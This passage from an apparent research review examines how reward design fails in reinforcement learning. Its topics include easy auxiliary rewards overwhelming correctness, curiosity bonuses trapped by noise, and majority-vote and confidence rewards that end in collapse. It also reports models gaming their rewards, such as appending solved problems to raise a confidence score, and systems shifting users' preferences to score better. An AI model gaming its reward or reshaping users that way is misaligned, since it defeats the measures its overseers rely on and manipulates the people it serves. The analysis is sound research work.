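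Liu and colleagues report gains on other tasks. In one, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, with rewards for correct calls and correct format. Averaged over five runs, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and a format score of 80.7%, while GRPO reached 30.2% and 76.3%. GRPO without division by the standard deviation reached 29.3% accuracy but never produced the right format. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so format had little influence wherever both varied. The division can let a trivial term dominate, but it can also preserve the influence of a term the designer needs. It probably helped here by giving full-sized advantages to groups whose responses differed only in format.

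In another experiment, models trained on maths problems received equal rewards for correctness and for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows their accuracy on AIME, in percent.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 |

GDPO's accuracy was 2.3 to 6.3 points higher than GRPO's, but every model still ended less accurate than it started. The models became much more concise. With GDPO, the share of the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME answers over the length limit fell from 85.6% to 0.2%. For the smallest model, both methods nearly maximised the length reward within about 100 training steps while correctness fell. GDPO then recovered more of the lost correctness, so it limited the damage from the easier length reward but didn't prevent that reward's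 early rise.

### Where it did not help

Li and colleagues tested MO-GRPO and Dr. GRPO with the easy auxiliary rewards that had overwhelmed correctness under GRPO. The table shows pass@4.

| Auxiliary reward | Model | Correctness alone | MO-GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 1.7B | 0.481 | 0.151 | 0.174 |
| Short answer | 4B | 0.634 | 0.217 | 0.212 |
| Negative answer | 1.7B | 0.481 | 0.033 | 0.036 |
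| Negative answer | 4B | 0.634 | 0.021 | 0.039 |
| Under 60 ms | 1.7B | 0.325 | 0.148 | 0.132 |
| Under 60 ms | 4B | 0.593 | 0.372 | 0.391 |
| Under 3 ms | 1.7B | 0.325 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| Under 3 ms | 4B | 0.593 | 0.123 | 0.075 |

Both methods did about as badly as GRPO on the plain sum. Two Llama models also collapsed under both methods when trained with the reward for negative answers, and their pass@4 fell below 0.1.

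These results show that equalising the terms' variances doesn't generally protect the primary one. They don't contradict the translation results, because correctness and the auxiliary rewards were already on the same scale here, so MO-GRPO had no mismatch in scale to correct. The rewards differed in difficulty, and normalisation doesn't remove that difference. Normalising each term separately can even help a shortcut spread. If one answer in eight takes the shortcut and earns the auxiliary reward, that term gives the answer an advantage of 2.65, which can outweigh its loss on correctness when most of the other answers are wrong.

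The Dr. GRPO results are less informative about weights because Li and colleagues ran the method only with equal ones. With those weights, a short guess earned more reward on average than an attempt at a solution, so keeping them intact could not have made solving the better choice. The runs show that removing the division isn't enough to prevent collapse, but they don't test whether a small auxiliary weight works once the division is removed. Li and colleagues also didn't run GDPO, which has weights and a batch step that MO-GRPO lacks. With equal weights, GDPO is similar enough to MO-GRPO that it would probably have collapsed too, but its behaviour with a small auxiliary weight is unknown.

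### Lowering the auxiliary weight

Liu and colleagues varied the weight of the length reward for DeepSeek-R1-7B while keeping the weight of the correctness reward at 1. Reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the length limit. At 0.25, the model clearly wrote more long answers to AIME problems, with both GRPO and GDPO. The effect was therefore far from proportional to the change in weight.

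Li and colleagues used GRPO and gave the auxiliary reward between 10% and 50% of the total weight. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B with the reward for negative answers, every weight led to nearly all answers being negative and 2–3% being correct. Lower weights only delayed this result. At 10%, the outcome depended on both the model and the auxiliary reward, as the table shows. The last two columns give the weighted reward on new problems, calculated from the published rates as 0.9 times accuracy plus 0.1 times the auxiliary rate.

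| Auxiliary reward | Model | Pass@4 | Weighted reward | Same reward for the model trained on correctness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 1.7B | 0.202 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Short answer | 4B | 0.213 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Negative answer | 1.7B | 0.040 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Negative answer | 4B | 0.616 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

In the three failures, the model ended with a lower weighted reward than it would have earned by ignoring the auxiliary term, so the reward formula can't explain them, though it could explain the collapse with equal weights. These three failures are the best evidence that the training process can allow a minor term to dominate. The erasure of weights on hard prompts would produce this result, but a policy that had almost stopped attempting solutions could also remain in that state without any erasure. Repeating the runs with the same weights but without the division would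 help to separate the two explanations.

The success with Qwen3-4B shows that erasure doesn't always lead to takeover. Even after training, about 38% of new problems had no correct answer in four attempts, so many training groups probably had none either. The larger model started at about 5% accuracy, compared with 7% for the smaller one, but it learned to solve many more problems. Correct answers may have spread to enough groups before the shortcut became common. The same model and weight failed with the brevity reward, so a weight that is safe for one auxiliary term may not be safe for another.

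## Rewards computed from the learner's own state: novelty, confidence and majority votes

Most of the reward terms discussed so far follow fixed rules. An answer in the right format earns the same format score at the end of training as at the start, even if its advantage changes. Other terms depend on the learner itself, so the same behaviour can earn more or less as training goes on.

A novelty bonus rewards an agent for reaching situations it can't yet predict, so the bonus should shrink as the agent learns. A confidence reward is higher when a language model is more confident in its answer. Training on this reward makes the model more confident, which raises the reward further.

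### Novelty bonuses and the noisy television

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, rewarded agents for failing to predict what happens next. A second network, the predictor, predicts features of the next observation from the current observation and action, and the bonus is its squared error. Because the predictor trains on whatever the agent sees, its errors fall in familiar places and the agent gains more by moving on. If each visit to a room cuts the bonus by 10%, a bonus that starts at 1 falls to 0.35 after ten visits, and the total bonus from that room can never exceed 10.

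Burda and colleagues trained agents on this bonus alone. With one choice of features, the agents collected more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games. They also tended to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, where the predictor was already accurate.

The bonus doesn't shrink where the environment is truly random. The standard example is a television that shows random images. The agent can't predict the next image, so the error stays high however long it watches. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work. A television that gives a bonus of 0.5 at every step has a discounted value of 50 when γ is 0.99, which is more than the room above can ever provide. When Burda and colleagues put a television the agent could control into a maze, learning slowed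 drastically, though some long runs still reached the goal. The animated water in *Pokémon Red* held Whidden's agent in much the same way.

*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) measures how noise harms learning under a prediction-error bonus, using a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Half of the cells always show the same 200-pixel image, and the noisy cells show a new random image at every visit. After 35,000 steps, a predictor trained on a randomly moving agent's observations had an average error of 2.35 on the predictable cells. When the agent instead received a prediction-error bonus, the error was 7.11. Guessing 0.5 for every black-or-white pixel would give 7.07, so the second predictor had learned almost nothing about these cells.

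An early remedy was to reward the fall in the error instead of the error itself. The total reward then depends only on the starting and final error. If the error in a room falls from 1 to 0.2, the agent receives 0.8 in total, however many visits it makes. Television noise produces no lasting fall, so it yields little reward. On the same grid, this version ended with an error of 2.94, far better than the earlier 7.11 but still worse than moving at random.

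*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) changes the prediction task. A fixed network with random parameters turns each observation into a list of numbers, and the predictor learns to reproduce that list. The same observation always produces the same list, so the error falls even for a television once the predictor has seen its images often enough. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) points out that a television with an endless supply of new images could still trap the agent. According to *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023), the predictor eventually adapts so well that the bonus disappears, which is unhelpful if the agent hasn't found the task reward by then.

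Normalisation can also interfere with the shrinking of the bonus. Burda and colleagues divided the bonus by a running estimate of the spread of its returns. If such an estimate covers only recent steps, dividing by it enlarges a fading bonus, much as GRPO's division can enlarge a term with a small weight.

### When the bonus competes with the task

A novelty bonus that eventually fades can still outweigh the task reward early in training, when everything is new. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) shows this on a small map. The agent earns a task reward of 1 for every step it spends at a goal at the top. Red dots appear in new positions along a corridor at the bottom at the start of each episode, so they keep producing a novelty bonus. An agent trained on the sum of the two rewards did worse than one trained on the task reward alone,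 because the dots were easier to find than the goal.

The trouble is that the best weight for the bonus differs between tasks and changes during training. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the task as a constraint. The agent may collect novelty bonuses, but it must earn as much task reward as the best policy for the task would. Nobody knows what that policy would earn, so they train a second policy on the task alone and use it as the standard. The main policy maximises

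(1 + α) × task reward + bonus

and α changes according to

α ← α − β(J_mixed − J_task)

J_mixed and J_task are the task returns of the main policy and the second policy, and β is a step size. If the main policy's return is 8, the second policy's is 10, and β is 0.1, then α rises by 0.2 and the bonus gets less weight. If neither policy has found any task reward, the gap between their returns is zero and the agent keeps exploring.

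On the small map, α fell until the agent began to find the task reward, then levelled off and later rose. Across 61 Atari games, a run with the plain bonus had a 0.49 chance of beating one trained on the task alone, so on average the bonus did not help. With the constraint, the chance was 0.65. In the games where the plain bonus helped, the constrained version did about as well as the best unconstrained one, so it kept the benefits of exploration. It also had a 0.59 chance of beating a bonus that shrank on a fixed schedule. In the game *Carnival*, α fell near the end of training and the score jumped, which a schedule that only reduces exploration would have prevented. With another kind of novelty bonus, the gains were less consistent, so the method itself probably needs some tuning.

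### Training on the most common answer

Rewarding correctness requires a known correct answer. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces that answer with a vote. The model writes 64 answers to each question, and the most common final answer becomes the label, even if it has less than half of the votes. Answers that match the label earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. The model trains on the test questions themselves, without their solutions.

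Training with this reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 competition and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

Some of the gain in mathematics probably came from the model learning to finish its answers. A model that rambles or runs out of tokens can improve its score a lot this way without getting better at mathematics. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, a smaller model from the same family averaged about 2,300 tokens before training, with a limit of 3,072, and about 620 afterwards.

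### A wrong answer with 45% of the samples

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question in 45% of its samples, the right answer in 40%, and various other answers in the rest. In a group of 20 samples with these shares, nine match the most common answer and get a reward of 1. GRPO gives them an advantage of about 1.1 and gives the eight right answers about −0.9. If the reward were based on the true label, the right answers would get about 1.2 and the common wrong ones about −0.8.

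He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what happens when this repeats. Let p be the share of the most common answer. If training fully optimises the reward in each round, with a KL penalty of strength β for moving away from the policy at the start of that round, the new share is

p′ = kp / (kp + 1 − p), where k = exp(1/β)

Each round multiplies the odds of the most common answer, p/(1 − p), by k. With k at 2, the shares in the example develop like this:

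| Rounds | Common wrong answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0% | 40.0% | 15.0% |
| 1 | 62.1% | 27.6% | 10.3% |
| 2 | 76.6% | 17.0% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 86.7% | 9.6% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 96.3% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Real updates are smaller, so the process takes longer. He et al. prove that the share still converges to 1, as long as the same answer keeps winning the vote and every update increases its share. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proof. Neither proof depends on which answer is right, so the same result would hold for a right answer that started at 45%.

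A KL penalty measured from the original model could stop the growth. With k at 2, the wrong answer would stay at 62.1%. But a k of 2 requires β to be about 1.4. The training runs described below used 0.005 and 0.001, which make k so large that the limit is practically 100%.

When the model only slightly prefers a wrong answer, the right answer can still win the vote by chance, but this happens less often as the number of samples grows. In this example, if the other answers are scattered, the wrong answer wins about two thirds of votes with 64 samples and about 96% with 1,000. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate errors due to sampling from errors due to the model's own preference. More samples reduce the variation between votes, but they can't correct a model that prefers the wrong answer, and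 without outside labels there is generally no way to detect that preference.

### Rewarding certainty and self-approval

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward certainty directly. At each position in an answer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Their score, self-certainty, is the average over positions of

KL(U ‖ p) = −(1/V) Σ log(V × pⱼ)

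where V is the size of the vocabulary, U gives every token the same probability, and pⱼ is the model's probability for token j. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities score 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 score 0.43, and 0.97 with three times 0.01 scores 2.08. The score is the same whether or not the favoured token is right.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 maths problems and tested it on two maths benchmarks and one for programming. The table shows accuracy in percent.

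| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 |
| Correct answer | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 |

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, rewarding agreement with the majority vote worked as well as rewarding agreement with the true labels. Rewarding self-certainty worked slightly less well in mathematics but helped more with code. Zhao and colleagues saw no reward hacking when the policy scored its own answers, but one pass through their problems takes only about 59 updates, and other researchers found trouble after more updates than that.

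Small changes in how a reward measures confidence affect what the model learns. He et al. trained one model on five such rewards. A reward equal to the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because that probability is the product of the token probabilities and falls with each added token. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer scores 0.35 and a hundred-token answer scores 0.00003. Rewards for low average entropy, meaning little uncertainty per token, led to repetition, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

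A model can also judge its own answers. A study by He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote a solution, then answered a second prompt asking whether the solution was correct, and its verdict became the reward. Around training step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model found wrong solutions that it approved. Their accuracy then recovered, and true performance kept rising. The performance of an instruction-tuned model with 1.7 billion parameters rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. The untuned version learned with only one of the two judging prompts tested.

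Checking a sum is much easier than finding it, so Countdown is a favourable case for self-judging. The result is weak evidence about self-judged essays or proofs, where a model may miss the same mistakes when judging that it missed when writing.

In all these experiments, the model's own signal replaces correctness as the reward. Zhao and colleagues suggest adding the two together but didn't test it. Under GRPO, when a group has no correct answer, normalisation could cancel the effect of a small weight on the confidence term.

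### Gains followed by collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes for much longer. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate on new competition problems as before training. On two of the three training sets, it did as well as a model trained on true answers. On DAPO, the third and hardest set, with 17,398 problems, it peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the final performance of a model trained on true answers. Its accuracy then collapsed while its reward for matching the majority vote jumped, because it wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

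The formula for p doesn't predict the collapse in accuracy. If the model settled on its first majority answer to every question, its final accuracy would equal that of the first votes. Accuracy can fall far below that only if new answers start winning, which the proof assumes doesn't happen. He and colleagues attribute both the early gains and the collapse to sharpening, which amplifies the model's existing preferences, but sharpening each question separately explains only the gains.

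A policy that gives the same stock answer to every question always matches the majority vote and earns the maximum reward. Such an answer probably starts winning votes on hard questions. In Zuo and colleagues' AIME experiment, the most common answer initially made up only 16.6% of the samples, so a stock answer would need barely more than that to win a vote. Because all the questions share one network, each win makes the stock answer more likely on other questions too, where it can then win more votes.

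The evidence on difficulty fits this account. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on only the easiest third of DAPO, it didn't collapse in three passes through the data. They could select these problems without true labels by taking those on which the votes agreed most.

He and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by varying the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples while training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with the five confidence and voting rewards. Nearly every setting eventually failed, and the most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps. The number of training problems mattered more. In runs of 600 steps, the model stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. Repeating the 32-problem and 512-problem runs three times gave the same results. With so few problems, the model can memorise a separate answer to each, so it gains nothing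 by giving the same answer to all of them.

Whether training fails also depends on the starting model. With majority-vote rewards, a Llama base model failed by step 40 and a Qwen base model by step 200, but when a Qwen model had already been trained on worked reasoning, its rewards stayed more than 80% accurate throughout. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports failures under prolonged training for every model except one specialised in mathematics. That model stayed stable only with majority voting, and collapsed after about 200 steps when rewarded for self-certainty.

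A model that collapses in mathematics can still perform well on other tasks. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares performance on code and general knowledge before and after such a collapse. Models trained on majority votes did about as well as before, perhaps because they had mainly learned to end otherwise orderly reasoning with a consistent wrong answer. Confidence rewards, by contrast, had concentrated probability on a small set of tokens, which affects everything the model writes.

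### Why wrong votes can do little harm

Rewarding agreement with the majority vote can raise accuracy if the initial majority is right often enough. Suppose the right answer leads on 70 of 100 questions, with half the samples on each, and trails on the other 30, with 20% of the samples on each. If training raises every leading answer to 100% of the samples, the model's accuracy rises from 41% to 70%, although it can no longer solve the other 30 questions.

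Zuo and colleagues' model exceeded this limit. Its majority answers on MATH-500 were right 66.4% of the time before training, and its single answers were right 83.4% of the time afterwards. Sharpening can't produce the extra 17 points, so the model must have learned something on some questions that helped with others.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain how training on majority votes can make the right answer more likely even when the majority is wrong. Each update combines hundreds of questions, and at ordinary batch sizes a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. In the first batch they examined, the majority was wrong on 76 questions. The update based on votes still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them, to a first approximation.

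Errors that point in unrelated directions mostly cancel when updates from many questions are added together. If the useful part of the update is the same for every question, its total grows in proportion to the number of questions, while the total of the unrelated errors grows with the square root of that number. With 100 times as many questions, the useful part is 100 times larger and the total error is only ten times larger.

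Random label errors illustrate this exactly. If a program flips each 0 or 1 reward with probability ε, a reward of r becomes on average

(1 − ε)r + ε(1 − r) = ε + (1 − 2ε)r

Subtracting the group's mean removes the constant ε and leaves the true update multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With 30% of the rewards flipped (ε = 0.3), the average update is 40% as large but points in the same direction.

Reward errors that follow a common rule don't cancel out. Wilson and colleagues compared the direction of each update with the direction true labels would give, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Flipping about 20% of the rewards at random gave a score of 1.01, within measurement error of 1. Flipping the same share according to answer length reduced the score to 0.29, and flipping about 30% this way reduced it to −0.13, which means the update pointed partly the wrong way. Majority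 voting scored between 0.997 and 1.013 on five models. Self-certainty, after a correction for length, scored 0.94 to 0.97 on Qwen models but only 0.76 to 0.79 on two Llama models, because it favours confident-sounding answers to every question.

This is good evidence that voting works early in training. A stock answer is an error shared by every question, so by the same reasoning it should do serious damage once it appears. Wilson and colleagues followed only one model, for only 20 steps. By then, the majority answer had become correct on 13 of the 66 hard test problems where it had been wrong. But across all of MATH-500, majority accuracy had risen only from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% for training on true labels. The errors also added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

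Zuo and colleagues also defend the method by pointing to how many individual rewards are correct. On AIME, only 37% of the voted labels were right at first, but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong answers differed from the wrong label and correctly earned 0. This defence is weaker than it looks, because a wrong label rewards only wrong answers. Suppose 17% of the samples give the most common wrong answer, 5% give the right one, and the rest are scattered. Then 78% of the rewards are correct, but every answer that earns a reward is wrong. In the example with shares of 45% and 40%, only 15% of the rewards are correct.

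### Keeping the gain

Shafayat and colleagues kept most of the benefit by stopping training early. They set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers, and stopped when accuracy on these peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets was also close to its best at that point. With early stopping, the method needs some true labels, but far fewer than ordinary training.

They also tried breaking the loop by taking all the votes from the original model before training and keeping those labels fixed. Training became much more stable, and the results were about as good. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite for confidence rewards. When the original model scored the answers, the policy learned by about step 100 to append an already solved problem to each answer, which raised the score while accuracy collapsed.

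The two findings are compatible. With a fixed label, the policy can earn the reward for a question only by giving the labelled answer. A fixed confidence score applies to any text, so the policy can still search for text that scores well even when the feedback is removed.

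## Clicks and recommendations: when the policy changes the data behind its reward

A system that learns from clicks learns partly from the effects of its own earlier choices, even though clicks come from people and so seem to be more independent evidence than a model's confidence in its own answer. People can click only on what the system shows them, and what they saw yesterday may affect what they want today.

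### The advertisement in larger type

In the advertising example from Amodei and colleagues, the program shows popular ads in larger type, which attracts more clicks, so a brief burst of popularity can make an ad permanently dominant. The designer counted clicks to find out which ads were useful, but the count increasingly reflects how the program displayed them.

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) studies ad placement on the search engine Bing, where users notice ads in the main column more than ads in the sidebar. For each search, a statistical model estimates how likely a user is to click on each ad in each position. The program multiplies this estimate by the advertiser's bid and gives the best positions to the ads with the highest products. An ad also has to clear a minimum, called the reserve. The resulting clicks become training data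 for the model.

Bottou and colleagues also describe two slower loops. Users who see irrelevant ads either learn to ignore ads or switch to another search engine, and advertisers adjust their bids based on the results they get.

A common simplification treats the probability of a click as a position term multiplied by an ad term. Only the ad term measures merit, but a program that counts clicks rewards the product of the two. The position term is the one that can reinforce itself, and because it isn't a separate term in the objective, it has no weight that a designer could lower.

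### One lucky day

Suppose two equally good ads, A and B, share a page, and each gets clicks in proportion to its space. Every day the program divides the page in proportion to the previous day's clicks raised to a power g. Each ad normally gets 50 of the 100 daily clicks. One day, A happens to get 55 and B gets 45. Chance alone produces a split at least this uneven on more than a third of days.

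Tomorrow's ratio of A's clicks to B's is today's ratio raised to the power g. Each day therefore multiplies the logarithm of the ratio by g, so g is the loop gain. The table shows A's share of the clicks, assuming no further random variation.

| Days after the lucky day | Gain 0.5 | Gain 1 | Gain 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| 3 | 50.6% | 55.0% | 66.3% |
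| 5 | 50.2% | 55.0% | 82.1% |
| 8 | 50.0% | 55.0% | 99.4% |

With a gain of 1.5, A can win even if B is the better ad. Suppose B attracts 10% more clicks than A for the same space. A still takes over from any share above 54.8%, and its lucky day put it just above that. With a gain of 0.5, B recovers and settles at 54.8% of the clicks. It would get 52.4% if the two ads always had equal space, so a loop that settles can still exaggerate a real difference.

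### Separating merit from placement

Click records can mislead even someone who looks for the effect of placement. To find out whether a strong ad at the top of the main column helps or hurts the ad below it, Bottou and colleagues compared two groups of 2,000 Bing pages. Users clicked on the second ad 7.5% of the time when the model had given the top ad a high click estimate and 6.2% when it had given a low one, so a strong top ad seemed to help.

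Dividing the pages by the second ad's own click estimate reversed the conclusion. On pages with a low estimate, users clicked the second ad 4.8% of the time when it appeared below a strong ad and 5.1% of the time when it appeared below a weak one. On pages with a high estimate, the figures were 15.6% and 18.1%. This is probably because people searching for something to buy click more on ads in every position. Other hidden causes could reverse the result again.

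Their solution is to randomise part of the placement and then reweight the records. Each observation gets the weight

w = probability under the proposed rule / probability under the rule actually used

Suppose every page shows two ads, A and B, and a program chooses at random which one appears in large type, picking A on 90% of pages. Either ad is clicked 10% of the time when it is in large type and 4% of the time when it is in small type. Over 1,000 pages, A gets 90 + 4 = 94 clicks and B gets 10 + 36 = 46. To estimate the totals if each ad had an equal chance of large type, we multiply A's large-type clicks by 0.5/0.9 and its small-type clicks by 0.5/0.1, which gives 50 + 20 = 70. For B, we multiply large-type clicks by 0.5/0.1 and small-type clicks by 0.5/0.9, which also gives 70. The ads are equally good, and A got about twice as many clicks only because it appeared in large type more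 often.

If B had never appeared in large type, there would be no observations to reweight. Rare placements also get large weights, which make the estimate noisy. Bottou and colleagues therefore drop observations whose weight exceeds a limit and calculate how much dropping them could change the estimate.

They tested the method on 22 million result pages over five weeks, multiplying the reserve for the main column by random factors, mostly between 0.52 and 1.74. From these data they estimated what would happen if the reserve were about 18% lower. The estimates closely matched measurements from a separate set of pages where they had lowered it. The randomisation slightly increased the number of ads in the main column but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

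This is strong evidence that a company can measure the effect of placement cheaply. However, the estimates correct the training data without accounting for the two slower feedback loops, because they assume that users and advertisers don't react to the change. Bottou and colleagues worked out how to estimate the shift in advertisers' bids after a very small change, but for users they only outlined the experiments needed.

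### When a user's interests run away

In the example with two ads, users' tastes never change. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied what happens when recommendations change what a user wants. Let μ be a user's interest in an item, positive for liking and negative for dislike. In their simplest model, each showing changes it to

μ′ = (1 + k)μ + b

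The loop gain is 1 + k and the constant input is b, so interest settles at −b/k if the gain is between −1 and 1. If the gain is above 1, interest normally grows exponentially. If the gain is below −1, interest alternates between liking and dislike, with larger swings each time.

Jiang and colleagues also allow random changes in interest, and they define two kinds of degeneration. Interest degenerates weakly if its distance from the starting point eventually exceeds any given limit, even if it later returns. It degenerates strongly if the distance eventually stays above any given limit. They prove that interest in an item degenerates weakly if the system never stops showing the item, provided that high interest always has some chance of rising further and low interest some chance of falling further.

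That condition is so mild that weak degeneration is poor evidence of a feedback loop. A random walk meets it, and so does an interest that usually drifts back to normal, because a long enough run of random steps in the same direction will eventually carry it past any limit. Strong degeneration is more informative. The proof of it assumes that steps are limited in size and that, at the extremes, interest drifts further outwards on average.

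Jiang and colleagues then simulated a recommender that shows a user five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. The user is more likely to click on items that interest them more. A click changes the user's interest in an item by δ, and ignoring the item changes it by −δ, where δ is drawn at random for each item between −0.01 and 0.01. They state that interest in every item runs to an extreme, but that can be true only where δ is positive. Where δ is negative, a click lowers interest and ignoring the item raises it, which pushes interest back from either extreme.

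Four of the five recommenders soon narrowed the user's interests and the recommendations to the five most strongly reinforced items. The fifth picked items at random, and the user's interests drifted much more slowly. Recommenders given the user's true interests caused faster degeneration than ones that had to learn them from clicks, so a more accurate model can make this problem worse. Adding a little noise to an accurate recommender sped up degeneration further, because the noise helped it find items that reinforced themselves more strongly. Larger amounts of noise slowed degeneration.

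Continual random exploration and a steady supply of new items were the most effective remedies. With a fixed catalogue, a system that never stops recommending must show at least one item infinitely often. If the catalogue grows in proportion to time, the system can limit how often a user sees any one item. This didn't help the two recommenders with perfect knowledge, which kept choosing the self-reinforcing items. A real company can't observe interest directly or tell in advance which items reinforce themselves, so it would have to limit how often it shows every item.

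### Retraining that settles

Companies often retrain their models when the data changes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) works out when this leads to a stable result. A prediction is performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Take two versions of the bank's model whose parameters differ by a distance d, and retrain each on the data it produces. Three numbers limit how far apart the retrained versions can be:

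- The sensitivity, ε, limits how much the data respond to the model. The two sets of data differ by at most εd.
- The smoothness, β, limits how much the data affect the slope of the loss, the error that training minimises. The slopes differ by at most βεd.
- The strong convexity, κ, is the minimum rate at which the slope changes as the parameters move. Retraining stops where the slope is zero, so the new versions differ by at most βεd/κ.

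Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance by at most εβ/κ. This loop gain is below 1 exactly when the sensitivity ε is less than κ/β, the ratio of strong convexity to smoothness. Retraining then converges to a single stable model, which is the best fit to the data it produces. With a gain of 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to that model by a factor of about 1,000.

If the bound is 1 or more, retraining may still converge, but Perdomo and colleagues construct cases in which it doesn't. In one, the outcome is 1 if the model predicts less than one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates forever between predicting 1 and 0. Each prediction produces the opposite outcome, unlike in the advertising loop, where the outcome confirms the prediction. Failing to converge is therefore different from a takeover, and the bound doesn't distinguish between them.

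Data from outside the loop reduce the gain. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if a share α of the data doesn't react to the model, the bound is multiplied by 1 − α. A gain of 1.5 would fall to 0.9 if 40% of the data came from people the model doesn't affect.

The guarantee is hard to apply to modern recommenders. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the guarantee no longer holds if any of the three assumptions fails, and the loss of a neural network is generally not strongly convex. The condition is more useful for showing what makes a loop unstable than for proving that a particular system is stable.

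### A stable model can differ from the best one

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Suppose the coin has a 60% chance of heads without a forecast, and a forecast above 50% raises that chance by 0.3 times the excess. Forecasting 60% then raises the true chance to 63%, and retraining to forecast 63% raises it to 63.9%. With repeated retraining, the forecast and the true chance both settle at about 64.3%.

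A forecast of 75% has the lowest average squared error, 0.225, even though the coin then comes up heads only 67.5% of the time. The accurate forecast has an error of 0.230. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the wrong odds increase it. Repeated retraining doesn't find the 75% forecast, because each round treats the data as fixed.

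*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends these ideas to policies. A policy can change both the rewards and how one state leads to another, as when a self-driving car changes how pedestrians behave. In a small example from the paper, a policy chooses action *a* with probability θ and action *b* otherwise, where *a* earns 0.5 − εθ and *b* earns 0.5 + εθ. Always choosing *b* is stable and earns 0.5 per step. Choosing *a* 25% of the time makes *b* more valuable and earns 0.5 + ε/8 per step on average, or 0.525 if ε is 0.2.

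"Performative Reinforcement Learning" proves that repeated retraining converges if the objective includes a large enough penalty on policies that concentrate on a few states and actions. The required penalty strength is proportional to 1/(1 − γ)⁴ and to how sensitive the environment is to changes in the policy. Raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the required penalty 10,000 times larger.

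The requirement is extremely strict even at a discount factor of 0.9. In an environment with ten states where only the rewards react to the policy, with a sensitivity of 0.01, the formula gives a strength of about 76,000. If each state has two actions and no reward exceeds 1, the penalty would be at least 190,000, while the total discounted reward could not exceed 10. The policy would barely respond to its reward. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so much weaker penalties may work, but the theorem is little reassurance for systems that plan far ahead.

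*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) finds a comparable condition when the environment adapts over several rounds. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier methods all aimed for a stable policy, and proposes a method that aims for the highest reward after the environment has reacted. For a recommender, the highest reward may come from making users easier to please. A designer who objects to that might prefer the stable policy even though its reward is lower.

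### Hidden incentives to change the data

Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's data caused by its own behaviour. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, asked when a learner starts to benefit from such shifts without anyone intending it. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. A chatbot trained on user approval can also improve its score by changing its users. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to cause such shifts hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive didn't exist.

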